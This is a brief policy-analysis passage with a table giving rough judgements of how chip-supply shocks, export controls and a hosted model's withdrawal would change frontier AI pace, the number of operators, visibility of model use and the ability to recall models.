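The table gives rough judgements of how different shocks would affect oversight. An operator is anyone who runs a model on machines they control. Visibility is how easily a company or government can see what people do with models, and recall is the ability to withdraw a model from its users.

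| Shock | Frontier pace | Number of operators | Visibility of use | Ability to recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War over Taiwan | Much slower, unless military projects get most of the remaining chips | Little growth, because new machines are scarce too | Lower, as governments work in secret | Weaker where users move to open weights |
| Disaster at Taiwan's chip plants | Much slower for several years | Little growth at first, perhaps more once new plants open elsewhere | Mostly unchanged while a few large hosts serve most users | Somewhat weaker |
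| Failure of advanced packaging | Slower until packaging recovers | Higher, because gaming cards stay on sale | Lower for the users who go local | Weaker |
| Memory shortage | Slightly slower | Lower than otherwise, because local machines cost more | Mostly unchanged | Slightly weaker if customers choose hosted open models |
| Export controls on one country | Slower there, with little change elsewhere | Higher if its developers publish more weights | Lower where buyers smuggle chips | Weaker as more weights become public |
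| Withdrawal of one hosted model | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged | Mostly unchanged | Complete for that model, but lost for users who switch to downloaded ones |
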